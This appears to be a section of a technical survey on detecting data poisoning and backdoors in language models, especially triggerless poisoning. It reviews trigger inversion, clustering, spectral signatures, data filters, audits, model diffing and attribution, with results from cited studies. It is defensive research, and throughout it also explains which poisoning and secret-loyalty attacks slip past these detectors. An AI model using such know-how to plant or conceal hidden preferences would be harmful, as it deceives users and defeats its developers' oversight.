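Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model. For a candidate string t, a tester can measure

Δ(t) = average of S(t + x) − average of S(x),

where x runs over ordinary requests, t + x is the same request with the string added, and S, as before, is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A reliable trigger has a Δ close to 1. In a triggerless model, the behaviour appears on the affected subject whether or not the string is there, so Δ is close to zero for every string. At most, the search might find words that change the subject, such as a request for a poem.

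Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three patterns to narrow the search. First, a trigger captures the model's attention (the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input affects the next token) and makes the output much less random. Second, poisoned models tend to repeat memorised fragments of the poisoned data. Third, an incomplete trigger often still works. Of these, only the memorised fragments could help when there is no trigger.

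*Localize-and-Detect* ran this scanner on 18 triggerless models, eight clean models, and four models with triggers. The scanner flagged two of the four triggered models, with scores of 0.86 and 1.00, and none of the triggerless ones. The triggerless models' median score (0.14) was slightly lower than the clean models' (0.17). Text drawn from each of the 18 triggerless models contained fragments of the planted content, and for seven of them the complete planted content was among the scanner's top ten candidates. Someone reading those lists might notice an odd name, but the scanner tests whether a string works as a trigger, which these strings do not.

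Trigger searches often fail even when there is a trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use a model's gradients to build a string that produces the planted behaviour. The methods found strings that got past the models' safety training in general, but never the planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a post about the same project that they recovered the trigger 42% of the time with a method that also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals. Trying each string on a list of candidates found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the list has to include the planted string.

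Testers also can't count on a model to produce its trigger unprompted. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to a planted backdoor about Harry Potter. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that backdoors were much harder to detect when the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data either more aggressively or more conservatively than usual.

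Poisoning is far easier to detect when the tester already has the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and internal features that separate prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. No equivalent test exists for a triggerless model, because there are no triggered prompts to compare with the rest.

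### Clusters and outlying directions

Two other standard methods look for poisoned examples in the training data. One of them, activation clustering, runs each example through the trained model, records the activations in the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups. With a backdoor, the model can reach similar outputs for different reasons, responding to the trigger in poisoned examples and to the content in clean ones, so the two kinds should form separate groups. Without a trigger, a poisoned program may differ from a clean one by a single word, and the model processes both in much the same way. The usual algorithm still returns two groups, but they may not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

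Spectral signatures look for a direction in which the activations vary unusually widely. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average activations differ from those of clean examples by a vector δ. If the two groups are otherwise equally spread out, with covariance Σ, the covariance of the whole dataset is

Σ + ε(1 − ε) δδᵀ.

The method finds the direction of greatest variance and flags the examples that lie furthest along it. This works only if the poisoned examples add enough variance to stand out. They add ε(1 − ε)|δ|², where ε is the poison rate and δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean averages. At a poison rate of 1%, the averages have to differ by about ten times the clean data's standard deviation along its most variable direction. At 20%, two and a half times is enough. A trigger shared by all poisoned examples can produce a gap that large. Without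 one, the poisoned examples may have little in common that distinguishes them from clean ones.

Schuster and colleagues tested both methods on their code completion attacks and gave the defender a large advantage by letting it use the attacker's poisoned files to set up the detectors. Only the attack on one repository has a trigger. The table shows the share of clean files each method wrongly flagged and the share of poisoned files it caught.

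| Model, insecure option and attack | Clustering, clean flagged | Clustering, poisoned caught | Spectral, clean flagged | Spectral, poisoned caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, all users | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB, one repository | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, all users | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, one repository | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
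| Pythia, ECB, all users | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, ECB, one repository | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, all users | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, one repository | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

Clustering wrongly flagged an average of 62% of clean files when the attack had no trigger and 46% when it had one. The difference comes entirely from the ECB attacks. The averages for spectral signatures were 52% without a trigger and 54% with one, so the trigger made no real difference. Both methods would discard much of a legitimate corpus with or without a trigger.

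Even the best triggerless result in the table would be hard to use. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 files, 1,000 of them poisoned, a detector that catches 98.0% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 20.5% of the clean ones would flag about 21,000 files. Fewer than one in twenty of those would be poisoned.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to repair the models without finding the poison. Their method, fine-pruning, removes the least active units in the last layer and then trains the model on data known to be clean. In GPT-2 models trained on the triggerless poison, the share of test files where ECB was the top suggestion fell from 100% to 0%, and the share for SSLv3 fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. The top five suggestions also included the programmer's actual choice less often, by about 2 percentage points in GPT-2 and 7 in Pythia. The method needs a small, representative dataset that the model's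 developer can trust.

Improta tested both detectors on three small models that write Python from descriptions, again without a trigger. The highest F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering, both with 20% of the examples poisoned. At that rate, flagging every example would score 0.33. On entirely clean data, one version of clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples and another only 1%, so the result depends on settings that a defender would have to choose without knowing which examples are poisoned. Static analysis did better, with a top score of 0.70, because it searches for insecure code and doesn't need a trigger. The study didn't test a triggered attack for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the missing trigger.

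### Filters that read the training data

*Phantom Transfer* tested 11 data-level defences on short, ordinary answers written by a teacher model that secretly favoured a person, religion or country. The informed versions of the filters assumed a defender who knew far more than a real one would. For example, the researchers told the informed judge, a language model, which entity the attack promoted, how the attack worked and which model had written the data.

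The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the promoted entity as its favourite after training on the defended data, averaged over four entities, along with the lowest and highest rates.

| Defence | What the defender has | Average rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random (control) | Nothing | 60% | 36–78% |
| Word frequencies | An ordinary dataset | 63% | 36–84% |
| Word frequencies, informed | A clean version of the same dataset | 61% | 34–84% |
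| Judge | A general suspicion of poisoning | 54% | 34–74% |
| Judge, informed | A full description of the attack | 50% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrase every answer | Nothing | 33% | 22–52% |
| Activation clustering | Nothing | 50% | 30–64% |
| Spectral signatures | Nothing | 63% | 36–78% |
| SPECTRE, a sturdier variant of spectral signatures | Nothing | 58% | 36–82% |
| Isolation forest, which finds isolated points | Nothing | 57% | 32–76% |
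| Trained classifier | Known poisoned examples for all four entities | 32% | 0–56% |

Each rate comes from asking one model 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the entity. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2%, even though it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Paraphrasing and the trained classifier each roughly halved the average effect. The paper calls the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal. That understates the effect of paraphrasing, but the data would still be unsafe to use after either defense.

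The four methods based on clusters and outliers could hardly have worked here, because every example in these datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from. They also used a separate model's numerical summaries of the text instead of the student's own activations. Their failure is therefore little evidence of how they would do on a dataset with a few poisoned examples. The judge's failure depends partly on the model used as judge, since Feng and colleagues had more success with a newer one.

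These filters also failed against an attack with a trigger, so the lack of one doesn't explain their failure. In that version, mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism, and the poison still survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. The poisoned text looks harmless in both versions. When the poison had recognisable content, the same judge caught all of it, including a backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word and, once informed, a triggerless dataset of details from Hitler's biography.

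In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used openly alarming text to train Qwen models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician. A language model that rated how concerning each conversation was could pick out the poisoned ones even when they made up only 3.125% of the training data, although its precision fell as their share shrank.

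### Why benchmarks miss a changed preference

Developers routinely test new models on capability benchmarks, which score answers as right or wrong and average over many subjects. If a web server works equally well with Flask and FastAPI, a test that runs the program gives both full marks, so it won't detect a poisoned preference for one of them. False answers lower the score, but rarely enough to notice. If 10 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concern the poisoned subject and the model now gets all ten wrong, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points. Benchmark scores also barely changed in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

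Some poisoned models leave traces on benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data and found almost no difference on three common tests, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the changes in accuracy ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. A change that large is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

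For many choices, such as how often a model should recommend Renault over Citroen, there is also no agreed normal rate to compare with. Cryptographers do agree that a new program shouldn't use ECB, so a large share of ECB is a problem whatever caused it. A tester can use another model as the reference, but clean models also differ from each other, as Amplifying found when it compared Claude models' choices of tools.

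### How many answers a search needs

Suppose the tester does have a trusted reference model, which recommends some product in 5% of its answers, and wants to find out whether a suspect model does so in 10%. The approximate number of answers needed from each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and z₂ the chance of noticing a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 answers from each model.

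This calculation is for one question. A tester who doesn't know which default has changed might ask 10,000 questions, and at the 5% level about 500 questions with unchanged defaults would look different by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 4.56. Each question then needs about 1,600 answers, or 16 million per model for all 10,000 questions. The tester could reduce this to about 5 million by collecting 430 answers to each question and retesting only the suspicious questions, but would then miss more real differences.

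Large shifts take far fewer answers to detect. If the rate rises from 5% to 75%, about 30 answers per question are enough even with the correction, or 300,000 per model. A tester can also pool answers across related questions. For example, if poisoning affects all encryption scripts, the tester can ask for 43 different scripts ten times each. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes read the rate from them without drawing samples.

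The calculation assumes that one of the 10,000 questions touches the affected subject. More answers to the wrong questions don't help.

### Why the right question can be enough

There is a good argument that triggerless poisoning is easier to detect than a backdoor. A backdoor attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think of, and the model can pass every test that lacks it. Without a trigger, the attacker can't hide the behaviour from testers, because it has to appear for ordinary users making ordinary requests. If a poisoned coding assistant imports a malicious library in 75% of encryption scripts, the first encryption script a tester asks for will probably contain it. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or the training data. Users can also notice unusual behaviour themselves, as they did within days with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

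The audits in *Phantom Transfer* support this argument. The researchers asked each model four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, without including the trigger. GPT-5 then judged whether anything seemed wrong. The table shows how often it flagged models with an untriggered preference for Reagan and models with a triggered preference for Catholicism.

| Audited model | Triggerless preference | Triggered preference |
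|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions worked better on the triggerless version of all four models, most clearly on the two GPT models and OLMo-2. The researchers also wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue it. This raised suspicion in every audit of the triggerless OLMo-2 model but only 10% of audits of the triggered one. For Gemma-3, the rates were 60% for the triggerless model and 50% for the triggered one, little higher than the control's 40%.

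An audit can flag a model as suspicious without identifying what was planted in it, however. In the direct-question audits of the triggerless models, the judge's explanations mentioned Reagan 40% of the time for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and never for the other two. The only clean control was a Gemma-3 model, so the other three models have no clean counterpart in the test. The control's 30% false-alarm rate would be a problem for anyone who audits many clean models. The questions also suited the attack, since they asked about favourites and loyalties and the attack had planted a favourite. They probably wouldn't reveal an attack that changed the encryption mode a model uses by default.

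An automated audit without such a focus found little. Petri is a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns and a third scores the conversation. With its standard instructions, Petri gave the triggerless models scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and gave the control 6.4. When the researchers instructed it to look for favouritism, the score for unusually positive sentiment was 1.0 to 1.1 for three of the models, 2.2 for Gemma-3 and 1.0 for the control.

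Audits of conditional behaviour can do even worse. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors increasing amounts of information about their models, which were secretly loyal to a politician. Five techniques, including direct questions and prepared answer openings, never revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that one was possible, or when the auditor knew the condition that activated it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the techniques revealed the loyalty in at most 5 of 30 answers (17%).

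People can also see a changed default many times without recognising it. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' user study, for example, did not notice that the service they were using had been replaced. The flattering version of GPT-4o affected conversations on every subject, whereas a preference for one library looks like a reasonable choice to each person who sees it. Noticing the pattern requires seeing many users' answers, as the model's developer can.

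### Comparing a model with its base

*Localize-and-Detect* describes an audit that searches for a triggerless change without knowing the task or the planted content. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model that the developer started from. First, the base model begins an answer to each of 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks. Both models then assign probabilities to the next token at up to 64 positions in each answer. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, the audit measures the difference at each position as

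D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If GCM's share of a model's encryption modes falls from 80% to 45% and ECB's rises from 5% to 40%, D is about 0.15 at the token that selects the mode. Averaged over 64 positions, with nothing else changed, it is only about 0.002, so this step favours changes that affect many tokens.

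The audit then takes the three tasks with the largest average difference and draws 90 answers from each model on each task. It reports poisoning if some word or short phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's answers. It ignores words that come from the prompt.

The researchers tested the audit on 216 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to write "make sure" often in summaries. Strong attacks were much easier to find. Among the Llama models, the audit named the right task for 45 of the 53 that showed the planted content in at least 60% of answers, but for only 11 of the 55 that showed it less often.

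These results depend on the base model. When the researchers gave the second step the right task but removed the comparison with the base model's answers, it caught 107 of the 108 Llama models but also flagged 96 of 430 clean cases. With the comparison, it caught 64 and flagged no clean cases. The planted phrase is often no more frequent than many innocent ones, and only comparison with the base model shows which phrases are new.

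The auditor also needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the researchers took that task off the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. Rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker. A developer fine-tuning an open model usually has the base model, and the first step needs only the five most probable tokens at each position. But the method finds only changes made after the base model was trained, so it would miss a brand preference planted in pretraining.

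### Comparing internals

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two models instead of their answers. In *Localize-and-Detect*, differences in hidden states placed the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, and differences in the last attention layer's output did so for 29, compared with 73 for next-token probabilities.

When the researchers also used clean fine-tuned models as a reference, the internal comparison put the right task in the top three in all 108 cases. This requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which an auditor who doesn't know the task is unlikely to have. The attention comparison also ranked the task first in clean models trained on it, so it detects training on a task rather than poisoning. Another method used a model's internal state to predict whether a particular answer contained planted content. It scored 0.519 on a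 scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Other work suggests that a model's internals can at least point to the right subject. *Phantom Transfer* cites a 2026 finding by Minder and colleagues that differences in activations before and after fine-tuning reveal what a narrow training set was about. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a score based on activations ranked the one text related to the Harry Potter backdoor second among 512. That text concerned the Harry Potter books but would not have activated the backdoor. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so a person still had to recognise which result mattered.

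### Tracing an answer to its training data

Data attribution starts from a suspicious answer and looks for the training examples that made it more likely. One common approach uses gradients. If a model takes a small training step of size η on example z, the log-probability of answer a changes by about

η g(a) · g(z),

where g(a) and g(z) are the directions in weight space that most increase the probability of the answer and of the example. Examples with large positive values are the main suspects. Removing them and retraining the model then tests whether they caused the answer.

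This method needs no trigger, but it requires the training data, the weights and an answer that someone already considers wrong. Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor shouldn't count on having the data, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples or the auditor may work for a different organisation. Their tests assume that the auditor has the weights and knows the attacker's objective. They think even a good backdoor is impossible to find without knowing the objective, because models respond to countless harmless instructions that work like triggers, such as a request to reply in Spanish.

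Attribution has had mixed results so far. Goodfire succeeded with OLMo's compliance with harmful requests, while Rosser and Lee mostly failed with the model's more ordinary habits. Attribution should work best when a few examples contain the unwanted behaviour, as in the coding dataset that imports bs5. In the *Phantom Transfer* datasets, thousands of answers may each contribute a little to the preference, in which case no small group of examples would account for it.
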